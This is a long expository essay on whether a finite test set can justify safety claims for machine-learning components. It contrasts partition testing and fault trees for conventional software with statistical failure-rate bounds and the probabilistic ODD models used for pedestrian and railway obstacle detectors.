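# Whether a test set is sufficient evidence for a machine-learning component

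## How a finite set of tests can support conventional software

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour developers fit to example data instead of writing as rules. The software that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images is usually a learned component, and engineers are working on similar ones for trains and aircraft. Before such a component goes into a vehicle, someone has to judge whether it is safe enough. The first evidence available is generally its score on a test set, a collection of inputs for which people have recorded the right answers. Whether that score is enough is a question of evidence sufficiency, which means whether the evidence for a claim justifies the confidence placed in the claim.

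Safety engineers have two reasonable arguments for relying on a finite set of tests for conventional software, in which programmers write the rules themselves. The first is that a few well-chosen tests can represent all the tests nobody ran. The second is that an analyst can trace each hazard back to a finite list of causes. Neither argument carries over to learned components, but to see why, one must first understand how the arguments work for conventional software.

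### Inputs, test sets and scores

The input domain of a component is the set of all inputs it could receive in its intended use, and it is nearly always too large to test in full. *Software Testing*, a chapter of the SWEBOK reference guide to software engineering, therefore defines testing as checking a program's behaviour on a finite set of test cases selected from a "usually infinite" domain. In *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997), a test case is a single input on which the tester runs the program, and a test set is a set of test cases.

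Vehicle makers narrow the input domain by stating an operational design domain (ODD), the road, weather and speed conditions in which the system is meant to work. Engineers use an operational profile to describe how often each kind of input within the ODD occurs in real use, giving each kind a probability. Two cars may have the same pedestrian detector and the same ODD but different profiles, because one drives mostly in a city centre and the other on ring roads. Their failure rates may also differ, since the failure rate is the probability of an unacceptable output on an input drawn from the profile. A test set is representative if its inputs occur in the same proportions as in the profile.

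Developers of a learned component typically use supervised learning. They collect inputs and label each one with the output they want. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the component's parameters, of which a large neural network has millions, to bring its outputs on these examples close to the labels. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, give the example of images of handwritten digits, each labelled 0 to 9. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, explains that data essentially determine the behaviour of a learned component, whereas instructions do so for a classical algorithm.

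Developers score the finished component by running it on labelled examples kept out of training and counting the acceptable answers. A pedestrian detector that gives an acceptable answer on 9,870 of 10,000 such images has an accuracy of 98.7% and a test error of 1.3%. Ellis and colleagues warn that test-set accuracy can lead to overconfidence, because relying on it means assuming that most future data will resemble the data already seen. They also say that such figures are used as supporting evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

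### One test for a whole class of inputs

Conventional testing is easiest to follow on a very small program. Suppose a car's speed-warning function receives the speed as a whole number from 0 to 255. Its specification requires silence up to 120 km/h, a warning from 121 to 250, and a fault lamp from 251 to 255, which the sensor sends only as error codes. The programmer has written this as a chain of comparisons and added a branch that is not in the specification. This branch treats readings below 5 as standstill and returns silence at once.

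A tester could try all 256 input values, but four inputs of the same size would have more than four billion combinations. Testers therefore divide the input domain into equivalence classes, which are sets of inputs they assume the program treats alike. The specification here gives three classes, and the extra branch in the code splits the silent range in two, making four.

| Speed reading | Required output | Test inside the class | Boundary values |
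|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | silence | 2 | 0, 4 |
| 5–120 | silence | 60 | 5, 120 |
| 121–250 | warning | 180 | 121, 250 |
| 251–255 | fault lamp | 253 | 251, 255 |

The tests include boundary values because programmers often make mistakes at the edge of a range. If the programmer had typed "120 or more" where the specification has "more than 120", only the test at 120 would fail out of the twelve in the table.

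Twelve tests now stand for 256 inputs. The textbook chapter *Input Space Partitioning* states the assumption behind this step, which is that any values meeting the same test requirement will be "just as good". Its usual name is the uniformity hypothesis: if the program handles one input of a class correctly, it handles all of them correctly. Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991), in *Software Testing based on Formal Specifications*, wrote it as a formula. For a property φ that the program should have, and for any value v₀ in the class,

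φ(v₀) ⇒ φ(v) for every v in the class.

They concede that this hypothesis is strong and "may seem unreasonable at first glance", but defend it by arguing that testers assume it all the time without writing it down.

A decade earlier, Weyuker and Ostrand (1980) had proposed the concept of a revealing subdomain in *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains*. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, describe a subdomain as revealing if the program either succeeds on all its members or fails on all of them. This is the uniformity hypothesis in another form. Since v₀ may be any member of the class, a class that satisfies the formula cannot contain both a success and a failure.

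For the speed warning, the reason to believe the hypothesis is in the code. Every reading from 5 to 120 goes through the same comparisons, with the same results, and reaches the same return statement, so nothing in the program could make it treat 61 differently from 60.

The classes need more care when the inputs have more structure. In one example from Bernot and colleagues, a function inserts a number into a sorted list. One rule of its specification applies only if the new number is no greater than the first number in the list. A tester who treats all numbers as one class might insert 2 into a list that starts with 0. The rule does not apply to that case, so the test does not check the rule. The classes therefore have to follow the case distinctions in the specification. Lists can also grow without limit, so Bernot and colleagues add a regularity hypothesis: if the property holds for every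 list up to a certain size, it holds for all lists. With the limit they use as an example, a tester need only try lists of zero, one and two elements.

Each hypothesis of this kind allows a smaller test set. In *Testing can be formal, too*, Gaudel (1995) explains that, under minimal assumptions, passing an exhaustive test set is equivalent to meeting the specification, and that selecting a finite part of that set adds hypotheses about the program. Bernot and colleagues remark that the most extreme hypothesis is that the program is correct, which leaves the test set empty.

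Hamlet and Taylor turned this point into an objection. If inputs are grouped by both the output the specification prescribes and the output the program gives, the program is either right on every input in a class or wrong on every input in it, so one test from each class would settle whether the program is correct. But the tester does not know which of the "wrong" classes have members. In the mistyped speed warning, exactly one does, and it contains only 120, which someone unaware of the slip has no particular reason to test. Showing that all the wrong classes are empty would prove the program correct and make the tests superfluous. If the classes are imperfect, a large one may still mix successes and failures, and dividing the domain may have gained nothing.

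They also used a simulation model published earlier by Duran and Ntafos to compare partition testing with tests drawn at random from the whole domain. In one setting, there were 25 classes, each with a 2% chance of being one where nearly every input fails. Random testing found at least one failure almost as often as partition testing did. It was at least 80% as effective in all their variations on this model, and 32 random tests matched 25 tests placed one per class. Partition testing had a clear advantage only when the tester put extra tests in regions where failures were likely. These simulations assume failure rates, and the two authors say that empirical studies would have to validate the theory. Still, the results suggest that a partition's value comes from what the tester knows about the program. For the speed warning, that knowledge is close to complete because the code is only a few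 lines long and can be inspected.

### What code coverage adds

Suppose the programmer has left in a debugging line that sounds the warning at exactly 77. A tester who derived the classes from the specification alone would see every test pass. Code coverage guards against this. A coverage criterion is a rule about which parts of a program the tests must exercise, and Zhu and colleagues describe the common ones. Statement coverage requires the tests to execute every statement at least once, branch coverage requires them to take every transfer of control, and path coverage requires them to follow every route from entry to exit. In the example, branch coverage would stay below 100% until a test took the branch at 77.

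Aviation uses a more demanding criterion. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) concerns decisions that combine several conditions, and Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, note that avionics guidance uses it for software of the highest criticality. Each condition must take both truth values, and the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Their example is the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4". Eight combinations of truth values are possible, and four tests are enough:

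| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the first condition, tests 3 and 4 only in the second, and tests 1 and 4 only in the third. In each pair the decision changes. Tests 1 and 2 alone would give every condition and the decision both truth values, but a program missing the condition "b = 0" could pass both tests and would fail test 4.

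Coverage measures how much of the program the tests have run. Zhu and colleagues point out that it does not depend on whether the outputs were right, and that the exact relation between a coverage criterion and the reliability of the software that meets it "remains unclear". Coverage is also useful only if the program's logic is in its branches, which is hardly the case in a neural network.

### Tracing a hazard back to its causes

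Testing a single function does not show what happens when a sensor breaks or a wire comes loose. To analyze such failures, safety engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back through logical gates to basic events whose probabilities they know or can estimate. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it occur, while the event above an OR gate occurs if at least one does.

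In this example, the hazard is that a driver exceeds 120 km/h without noticing and gets no warning. The top of the fault tree is an AND gate with two inputs, "the driver exceeds the limit without noticing" and "no warning sounds". The second input has an OR gate beneath it, because the warning will be missing if the speed sensor reads too low or the buzzer fails. The assumed probabilities for one journey are 0.02 for the driver's lapse, 0.0001 for the sensor fault and 0.0004 for the buzzer failure.

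The OR gate gives the probability that at least one of the two devices fails:

1 − (1 − 0.0001) × (1 − 0.0004) ≈ 0.0005.

The AND gate multiplies this by the probability of the lapse:

0.02 × 0.0005 = 0.00001, or one journey in 100,000.

The calculation holds only if the list of causes is complete, the probabilities are known, and the basic events are independent of one another. Events can easily fail to be independent. For example, if the dashboard takes its speed from the same sensor, a low reading also misleads the driver. If the chance of a lapse rises to 0.5 whenever the sensor reads low, the hazard occurs on about one journey in 17,000.

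As for completeness, the tree has no basic event for an error in the warning function itself. An engineer can leave it out only because the code, the classes and the twelve tests give good reason to think the function is correct. Without that reason, the OR gate would need a third input with an unknown probability. If that probability were as high as 0.01, the hazard would occur about once in 4,800 journeys, and the figures for the sensor and buzzer would hardly matter. The fault-tree argument therefore depends on the testing argument. Fault trees can also support testing, and Hamlet and Taylor suggest using one to find test classes for catastrophic failures so rare that they may first show up in use.

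### Deductive and inductive support

Computer scientists have long disagreed about what a passed test proves. Zhu and colleagues begin their survey with Edsger Dijkstra's 1972 claim that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection*, seemed to contradict him by proving that properly structured tests can demonstrate that a program has no errors. Their theorem requires the rule for choosing tests to be reliable, meaning that if one test set chosen by the rule passes, all such sets pass, and valid, meaning that for every error, some such set would reveal it. Zhu and colleagues report that by 1976 William Howden had shown that no computable rule meets both requirements for programs in general. Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing software test data adequacy*, took the modest view that testing exists to uncover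 errors, not to certify correctness.

Dijkstra was right about tests taken alone, and the theorem concerns tests together with a premise about the program. Bernot and colleagues put the combination in one line, where H stands for the hypotheses, T for the test set, P for the program and SP for its specification:

H + Success(T) ⇒ Correctness(P, SP).

This support is deductive, so if the hypotheses (H) are true and the tests pass, the program must be correct. The only uncertainty is whether H is true, which an engineer can examine by reading the specification and the code. If H is true, one test can be enough for a class of inputs of any size.

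In inductive support, a tester draws inputs at random, sees how many the program gets right, and infers how it will probably do on the rest. The conclusion can be false even if every observation is correct. The inference also depends on how the tester draws the sample. According to Hamlet and Taylor, only tests that mimic the operational profile can give confidence in a program's daily performance, whereas tests designed to provoke failures are by nature unlike ordinary use. More tests strengthen the support, but the conclusion is still about a rate of failure across many inputs. A detector's score of 98.7% is inductive evidence of how often it errs, and it may still get the next image wrong.

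## The argument that a test set cannot be sufficient

Some safety engineers hold that a score such as 98.7% cannot by itself justify putting a detector in a car, however many images the test set contains. In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019) worked out what a test result would have to establish, and concluded that existing ways of measuring performance give a safety case only limited support. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) later examined what engineers still do not know after a component passes its tests. Neither paper dismisses testing, and Burton and Herd call tests against the safety requirements essential. They object only to relying on those tests alone.

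### The safety contract

The simplest standard would be a correct answer on every input. But nobody can write down in advance the correct answer for every possible camera image, and many errors have no bearing on safety. Burton and colleagues therefore use a safety contract, which limits both the inputs it covers and what the output has to achieve. If I is the input domain and M(i) is the component's output for input i, the contract is

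A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)) for every i in I.

A stands for the assumptions about the surroundings and the rest of the vehicle, and G for the guarantee. For a pedestrian detector, A might include a minimum size for the person in the image, and G might be that the detector places the person within a certain number of pixels of the true position. If an input breaks an assumption, the contract's guarantee does not apply, and the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle must handle that case.

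A single missed pedestrian would breach this contract, and Burton and Herd accept that any realistic learned component will go on making some errors. The probabilistic form allows for them:

P( G(i, M(i)) | A(i) ) > required performance.

Among the inputs that meet the assumptions, the share with an acceptable output must exceed a level the engineers set in advance. Burton and Herd weight each input by how often it occurs in the ODD, so the probability on the left is one minus the failure rate under the operational profile.

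Testers cannot observe that probability directly. They run the component on a subset S of the domain, calculate some measure E(S), such as the share of tests passed, and infer:

if E(S) > target, then P( G(i, M(i)) | A(i) ) > required performance.

In Bernot and colleagues' formula for conventional software, the hypotheses H made the step from S to the whole domain valid. H has no equivalent here, so something other than the test results has to justify that step. Burton and colleagues offer their formulas as a way to discuss when the step is sound, and do not claim that they form a complete mathematical model.

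### Four claims behind a test score

Burton and colleagues divide the inference into four claims. The test data must be able to reveal the faults that matter, the measure must be relevant to the performance the contract requires, the sample must be representative, and the result must extrapolate to the whole input domain.

A test set is poor at revealing faults because its score is an average. Suppose the 10,000 images behind the 98.7% score include 40 wheelchair users and the detector misses all of them. Those misses lower the score by only 0.4 percentage points and make up almost a third of the 130 errors, but the score would be the same if the errors were scattered at random. Testers can guard against this by scoring each group separately, but only for groups that someone thought to label. Burton and colleagues add that test sets are bad at finding robustness problems, where a change too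 slight for a person to notice alters the output.

Relevance is the claim that test sets support best, because a detector that fails on a realistic image has a real weakness, whereas many indirect measures have an unclear relation to safety. However, lenses, image filters and buffers process the picture before it reaches the network. If those in the vehicle differ from those used to record the data, the network may depend on features that the vehicle's camera does not produce. Burton and Herd also point out that testers often cannot check the guarantee itself, so they check measurable properties, such as precision or robustness to sensor noise, on the hypothesis that a component with those properties will meet the guarantee.

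A test set can be unrepresentative because developers generally take it from the same collection as the training data, so both share the same biases. If the recording cars never drove in snow, the detector was neither trained nor tested on snow. Even a perfectly representative sample can miss rare dangerous situations. A situation that occurs in one image in 100,000 has about a 90% chance of being absent from a random sample of 10,000. The tester can add such images deliberately, but the sample then no longer matches the operational profile, and its overall score no longer estimates the failure rate unless the tester reweights the results. Testers therefore face the same conflict that Hamlet and Taylor described between provoking failures and imitating daily use.

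Extrapolation is the hardest claim to support. Burton and colleagues say that the size and distribution of the data set limit the performance a tester can argue for, and that the result has to extend even to failures whose causes nobody has identified. These verdicts are engineering judgements. Apart from one experiment on a pedestrian detector, they did not measure how badly any of the claims fails in practice, so their list is better evidence of what a developer has to argue than of how wrong a particular score is.

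### Why equivalence classes do not close the gap

The uniformity hypothesis justified extrapolating from the speed warning's tests because the specification defined the input classes and the code gave reason to believe that the program handled all inputs in a class the same way. A pedestrian detector has no such specification or code.

Burton and colleagues observe that developers find machine learning attractive because it can infer a function that nobody has specified in detail. Delseny and colleagues list specifiability among the seven main challenges for certifying learned components. Burton and Herd use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. They trace it to the complexity of the environment and the system, and to the transfer of decisions from people to machines. For example, a component receives a grid of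 pixel values, and no rule about individual pixels separates a person carrying a large box from a box on a trolley, even though "pedestrian" seems a clear category to an engineer.

The tester can still define classes in human terms. Three kinds of light, four kinds of weather, three kinds of pedestrian and two degrees of concealment make 72 classes. One might be an adult in full view on a dry day. That class includes people in all sorts of clothing and postures, against all sorts of backgrounds, and the tester has no grounds for assuming that the network handles them alike. The network distinguishes between inputs using millions of fitted numbers, and no branch in the code corresponds to "adult" or "dry day".

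Making the classes smaller does not solve the problem. Burton and colleagues note that a model can confidently give entirely different labels to two images that look alike to a person. So even a class made up of one photograph and its near-copies could contain both a success and a failure. The 72 tests would still be worth running, since they might expose a weakness, but passing them proves nothing about the other members of each class.

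### The pedestrian masking study

Burton and colleagues' experiment illustrates how a network's internal distinctions can differ from a tester's. They started from the requirement that a detector recognise pedestrians even when street furniture or a pushchair hides part of the body. They looked inside the network instead of using the usual test, which is to include some partly hidden people in the test set and count the correct detections.

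The researchers trained SqueezeNet, a small image-recognition network, on CityPersons, a collection of street scenes with hand-drawn boxes around the pedestrians. Such a network computes many feature maps, each a grid of numbers showing where a learned pattern occurs in the image. The researchers looked for maps that responded to the lower body. They counted a map as active if its average value in the lower part of a pedestrian's box was higher than its average over the whole image. They then masked the lower half of every detected pedestrian in the 383 Munich test images and compared the activations with those for the unmasked images.

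For the ten feature maps that Burton and colleagues reported, the activation figure was between 80% and 85% when the lower body was visible and between 5% and 25% when it was masked. They concluded that these maps are particularly sensitive to the lower body and that looking only at predictions would not have revealed what caused them. They give "undue focus on lower body" as an example of a systematic problem that a test set may not reveal. If nearly everyone in the test images has visible legs, a detector that depends on legs can score very well but might do badly on a street where parked cars hide people from the waist down.

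The study does not establish that this detector would do so. The team chose the maps because they responded to the lower body, so a fall in activation was to be expected when the lower body was masked. They did not report how many of the masked pedestrians the network missed, and in their illustration it still detects a woman whose lower half is masked, though it also mistakes a road sign for a person. They measured the network's internal activity, and other feature maps may have compensated for the less active ones. Anyone who suspects that a detector depends on legs can also check with an ordinary test, by masking the legs and counting the detections. The study is therefore good evidence that a score does not show what the network relies on, but weak evidence of a dangerous failure that testing could not have found.

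### Why fault trees fail

In a fault tree for a conventional system, the basic events are failures of parts such as the speed sensor or the buzzer. When a detector misses a pedestrian, there may be no broken part. The camera works and the processor multiplies correctly, but the output is wrong because the fitted function is wrong for that image. Burton and Herd build on ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard for such hazards. It attributes them to an insufficiency in the system that is exposed by a triggering condition in the surroundings, such as low sun behind a person in pale clothing. An analyst can add known triggering conditions to a fault tree but not unknown ones, and nobody can say how many unknown ones there are.

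The analyst also lacks reliable probabilities for the known conditions. These depend on how often low sun and pale clothing coincide on the roads where the car will drive, and how often the network then fails. Even assigning a cause to an observed error is difficult. Burton and Herd give the example of inputs unlike the training data, where failures caused by the unfamiliarity are hard to separate from those caused by other weaknesses in the model.

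The assumption that components fail independently is just as doubtful. Suppose a car has two detectors, each of which misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If their errors are independent, an AND gate in the fault tree gives the probability that both miss the same pedestrian as one in a million. If a tenth of the pedestrians missed by one detector are also missed by the other, because both learned from similar images or face the same fog, that probability is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. An engineer can include a known common cause in the tree, but two learned components may share a gap in their data that no one has noticed.

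An engineer can enter the whole detector in the fault tree as a single basic event, using the failure rate from the tests, but the tree's result is then no more trustworthy than that rate.

### The assurance gap

Burton and Herd use the term "assurance gap" for the unknown difference between the failure rate estimated from tests and the failure rate in operation. The estimate is the share of sampled inputs that lead to failure, with each input counting equally. The rate in operation depends on the operational profile, which they argue nobody can fully describe for a system as complex as automated driving.

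Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 test images show daylight and 1,000 show night, and that the detector fails on 50 of the daylight images and 80 of the night ones. The overall failure rate is 1.3%. For a car that does 40% of its driving at night, the expected rate is 0.6 × 0.56% + 0.4 × 8%, or about 3.5%, nearly three times as high. The tester can easily make this correction because they have recorded the lighting, but they can't correct for a property that nobody recorded or for a kind of scene with no images.

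Burton and Herd classify what might be unknown using four levels of uncertainty from the economist Sheila Dow. The right-hand column shows how the levels apply to the detector.

| Level | What is uncertain | In the case of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance variation in the world itself | Who happens to be on the road, and in what light |
| 2 | How strongly the data support an estimate | Whether the 1.3% might really be 1.1% or 1.5% |
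| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete | Whether the images include all the kinds of scene that matter |
| 4 | Whether anyone knows the structure behind the outcomes | Which features of people and streets affect the network's errors |

Statisticians can quantify the uncertainty at levels 1 and 2. Ten times as many images from the same cameras and streets would make the range at level 2 about a third as wide, but would do little about a missing kind of scene or an unsuspected dependence on legs. Burton and Herd say the assurance gap is particularly sensitive to levels 3 and 4, where judgement increasingly replaces measurement. They would have high confidence in a safety argument only if the uncertainty is mild at all four levels, meaning engineers have enough information to make a precise judgement at each.

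Dow holds that a probability is measurable only if one knows for certain the range of possible outcomes and knows the structure that generates them. Applied strictly, this condition would disqualify much of ordinary statistics, since insurers, for example, rarely know the full structure behind their claims. Burton and Herd use the levels to find weak points in an argument, not to rule out every estimate. They think engineers can strengthen the argument by restricting where the system operates and by collecting observations after its release. Their scheme does not measure the size of the gap, which might be negligible for one detector and disastrous for another with the same score.

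### How much better off conventional software is

The sceptical argument draws much of its force from the comparison with conventional software, where a few tests seem to achieve so much. But researchers in software testing had doubts about that long before anyone put a neural network in a car. Hamlet and Taylor, whose simulations found little difference between partition testing and random testing, measured each method by its chance of finding at least one failure. If a program fails at rate θ, then n random tests have the chance

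1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ.

If the tester divides the domain into K classes with failure rates θ₁ to θ_K and runs nᵢ tests in class i, the chance is

1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − θ_K)^n_K.

Hamlet and Taylor kept the total number of tests equal and varied how the failures were distributed. In the model most favourable to partition testing, the classes are equally likely and the inputs that fail are exactly those in one class. With ten such classes, one test per class is certain to find a failure, while ten random tests find one 65% of the time. As the number of classes grows, the figure for random testing falls only to about 63%.

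In Hamlet and Taylor's more realistic simulations, the purity of the classes mattered surprisingly little. Partition testing lost at most 22% of its effectiveness when the failure rates of the bad classes ranged from 20% to 100% instead of from 90% to 100%. Partition testing benefited more when the failures lay in classes that random inputs seldom reach. In one such setting, it found a failure in 71% of cases, compared with 48% for random testing.

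Hamlet and Taylor calculate that if a program passes one test in each of 100 classes, the tester can be highly confident only that it fails less than about once in 25 uses. For 99% confidence that it fails less than once in a million uses, it would have to pass about 4.6 million tests drawn from the operational profile. They say that choosing the classes more cleverly cannot make up for such a difference.

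Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, investigated the same comparison analytically. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, restate their model, in which some inputs cause failures and the tester divides the domain into classes, then draws inputs with equal probability within each class. The main result is that dividing the domain can make the tester more or less likely to find a failure than random testing, depending on where the failures are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 inputs cause failures and the tester runs ten tests. Random testing finds a failure with probability 9.6%. If the tester instead divides the domain into classes of 100 and 900 inputs and runs five tests in each, the probability rises to 41% when all ten failure-causing inputs are in the small class, but falls to 5.4% when they are all in the large class.

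Weyuker and Jeng found that a partition is valuable if it groups the failing inputs together, but can be worse than no partition if it does not. They also proved that partition testing is never worse than random testing when all classes have the same size and receive the same number of tests. Later work, summarised by Chen and colleagues, extended this guarantee to classes of unequal size, provided that the number of tests in each class is proportional to its size. When the location of the failures is unknown, any other allocation can do worse than random testing on some programs. In an experiment on published programs with planted errors, a refined version of the proportional method improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average.

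In *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies*, Nair, James and colleagues (1998) used a statistical comparison to defend partition testing and judged some of the earlier negative conclusions to be wrong. Hamlet and Taylor themselves considered the method essential to software development, especially for checking specifications and finding suspected faults, but they objected to treating a clean result as proof of reliability.

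These findings weaken the contrast between conventional and learned software but do not remove it. The figure of one failure in 25 applies when a tester knows nothing about the program except that it passed 100 tests. If the tester also had good reason to believe the uniformity hypothesis for all 100 classes, the same tests would show that the program is correct. Reading the code can supply that reason for a short function, but nobody reads every path of a million-line program so closely. Confidence in such a program rests partly on experience and sampling, as it does for a learned component. Conventional software still has the advantage that engineers can inspect at least its critical parts, many of which are small.

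Ordinary software and machine-learning components also differ in how they are repaired. A programmer who finds the debugging line that sounds a warning at 77 can delete it and check what else the deletion affects. A developer who finds that a detector misses wheelchair users has to collect more examples and retrain it, which may change its outputs on images without wheelchairs. Burton and Herd therefore ask developers to show that an update that improves one property does not unacceptably degrade others.

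The missing specification is only partly a consequence of machine learning. A programmer writing a pedestrian detector by hand would also have to decide what counts as a pedestrian, and would also be unable to list every scene. Conversely, Burton and Herd mention earlier work on a simple learned function whose developers could make a convincing safety case because they knew the relevant properties of the model and its environment with high certainty. The complexity of the task and the way engineers produced the software therefore both matter. Random testing from the operational profile requires no knowledge of the code, so it applies to learned components too.

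## The statistical answer: a representative random sample bounds the failure rate

Even without a specification or a network they can read, testers can estimate how often a detector fails under its operational profile by drawing a random sample from that profile and counting the failures. An estimated failure rate is a weaker claim than correctness on every image. On this view, a test set is sufficient evidence for a claim about the failure rate, as long as the sample is random.

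In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) defends this approach for systems that detect obstacles on railway lines. He argues that a network fitted to examples will always get some inputs wrong, so one failed test does not show that it is defective, and only the statistics of many tests can show whether it is good enough. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) take a similar view in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*. They add that testing a network without considering where it will operate is meaningless, because no learning method beats all others in every context.

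### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a detector has failure rate p, and testers run it on n inputs drawn independently from the profile. It passes each test with probability 1 − p, so it passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers choose n large enough that

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

A detector with a failure rate of p or higher would then have at most a 5% chance of passing every test case. If the testers' detector passes them all, they can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below p.

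Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p for small p. To support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the detector has to pass 29,956 tests. For 1 in a billion, it has to pass about 3 billion. Hamlet and Taylor's figure of 4.6 million tests comes from the same formula, with 0.01 in place of 0.05 and a rate of 1 in a million. The formula does not depend on the size of the input domain or on how the component works.

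A single failure weakens the claim considerably. The testers now need the probability of at most one failure to be no more than 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n p (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

This requires n to be about 4.74/p instead of 3/p. The table gives the corresponding figures for more failures, all at 95% confidence.

| Failures seen | Tests needed to claim less than 1 in 10,000 | What 30,000 tests support |
|---|---|---|
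| 0 | 30,000 | less than 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 | less than 1 in 6,300 |
| 2 | 63,000 | less than 1 in 4,800 |
| 5 | 105,100 | less than 1 in 2,900 |

Testers have to decide in advance how many tests to run and how many failures to allow. If they add more tests whenever failures exceed that limit, a bad detector gets several chances to pass. The tests must also be independent. A camera that records 30 images a second produces 30,000 in under 17 minutes, but those images show much the same street in the same light, so they provide far less evidence than 30,000 independent tests.

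### An average over inputs

The bound applies to the average failure rate over all inputs in the profile, so it can hide a rare weakness just as an accuracy score can. If one image in 100,000 shows a person lying in the road and the detector misses every one, the testers could still correctly claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

In an example from Wiesbrock, a train's detector is required to miss a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. It misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average miss rate is almost exactly at the limit, and Wiesbrock treats the requirement as formally met. He concludes that testers have to demonstrate the required rate for each group separately, by fixing the skin colour and drawing everything else from the profile. By the zero-failure bound,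 that takes about 300 million passed tests per group.

A claim about one particular image would need a test of that image.

### How the test mix changes the score

Wiesbrock uses a classifier of dog and cat pictures to show what happens if the sample is not representative. The classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and its developer has promised a German customer 90% accuracy. The customer hires two testers, who each choose 1,000 pictures. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, but neither tester takes this into account.

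| | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| The other tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| Proportions in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

The two testers would reach opposite conclusions about whether the developer kept his promise, even though they tested the same classifier and recorded their results correctly. Testing more pictures in the same proportions would only make each tester more confident in a wrong figure.

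Both testers can correct their results by reweighting, as with the day and night images. With weights of 3/7 for dogs and 4/7 for cats, both arrive at 90.7%. But the weighted figures differ in precision, because the tester with 900 dog pictures has only 100 cat pictures, and these now carry 57% of the weight.

### Ontologies with probabilities

A statistical office can say how many dogs and cats there are, but for a railway line someone has to estimate how often each combination of track, signal, weather and obstacle occurs. Wiesbrock proposes recording these estimates in a probabilistically extended ontology. An ontology here is a formal description of the things that can occur in the ODD, with their properties and relations.

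The modeller first lists the objects in the ODD and their properties. In Wiesbrock's railway example, a track is a series of parts, each with a length, a curvature and a direction, and a signal has a type, a state and a position relative to the track. The modeller then divides each measurable property into ranges, such as short and long. Two scenes belong to the same class if they match on everything listed. The ontology therefore divides the ODD into classes, much as a tester of conventional software divides the input domain.

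Next, testers assign each class a probability. If 3/7 of the animals are dogs and a third of the dogs are black, a picture shows a black dog with probability 1/7. Testers draw classes according to these probabilities, because trying every combination equally often would give the wrong proportions. Wiesbrock reports that in his earlier experiments even a rough statistical model did significantly better than choosing combinations evenly.

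A realistic ODD has too many combinations for anyone to enter each probability by hand. The modeller enters only how often each value of a property occurs on its own, and uses functions to describe dependencies between properties, such as that summer is warmer than winter and that there are fewer pedestrians on rainy days. An algorithm turns these entries into a Bayesian network, a model in which the probability of each value depends on the values already chosen. If the modeller later splits a range in two, the algorithm recalculates the rest.

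The modeller also has to decide when to stop dividing. Under Wiesbrock's adaptation of the uniformity hypothesis, the modeller should continue until the failure rate is probably the same throughout each class. This is weaker than the hypothesis for conventional software, because a class may contain both successes and failures. Uniformity still matters because a class such as "freight line, red signal, rain" fixes only the listed properties, and testers have to find or generate an actual picture. If the failure rate varies within the class, the result depends on which pictures they choose. Wiesbrock admits that such systematic refinement is hardly possible with realistic resources, and advises making the model as fine as practicable.

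With the probabilities in place, testers can calculate when to stop testing. Let p₀ be the highest failure rate they can accept and p̂ the rate they measure. In one of Wiesbrock's two plans, they choose a margin of error d and run

n ≥ (z/d)² p̂

tests, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. They accept the component if p̂ is below p₀ − d. Suppose p₀ is 1 in 10,000, the measured rate is half of that, and the margin is 0.4 in 10,000. The formula then asks for about 120,000 tests.

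The other plan limits two kinds of mistake. Testers expect the true rate p to be about p₀/2 and want to avoid rejecting a component that is as good as that, as well as accepting one whose rate is really p₀. They need

n ≥ [z_α √(p(1 − p)) + z_β √(p₀(1 − p₀))]² / (p − p₀)²

tests, where z_α and z_β depend on the chance of each mistake that they will tolerate. With 5% for both, z_α and z_β are 1.645, and the same p₀ of 1 in 10,000 requires about 315,000 tests. That is ten times as many as the zero-failure bound, but a component with a rate of p₀/2 has only a 22% chance of passing 30,000 tests without a failure. The larger test is the price of recognising a good component reliably.

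Collecting and labelling so many images is slow, so Wiesbrock recommends generating them by simulation. Testers can also reuse old results by assigning each test to a class and reweighting, provided that every class with a noticeable probability contains some tests. Either way, the result applies to the profile written into the ontology, which may not match the railway. Because the profile is written down, a customer or an auditor can check its assumptions.

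### Adding up cells of the input domain

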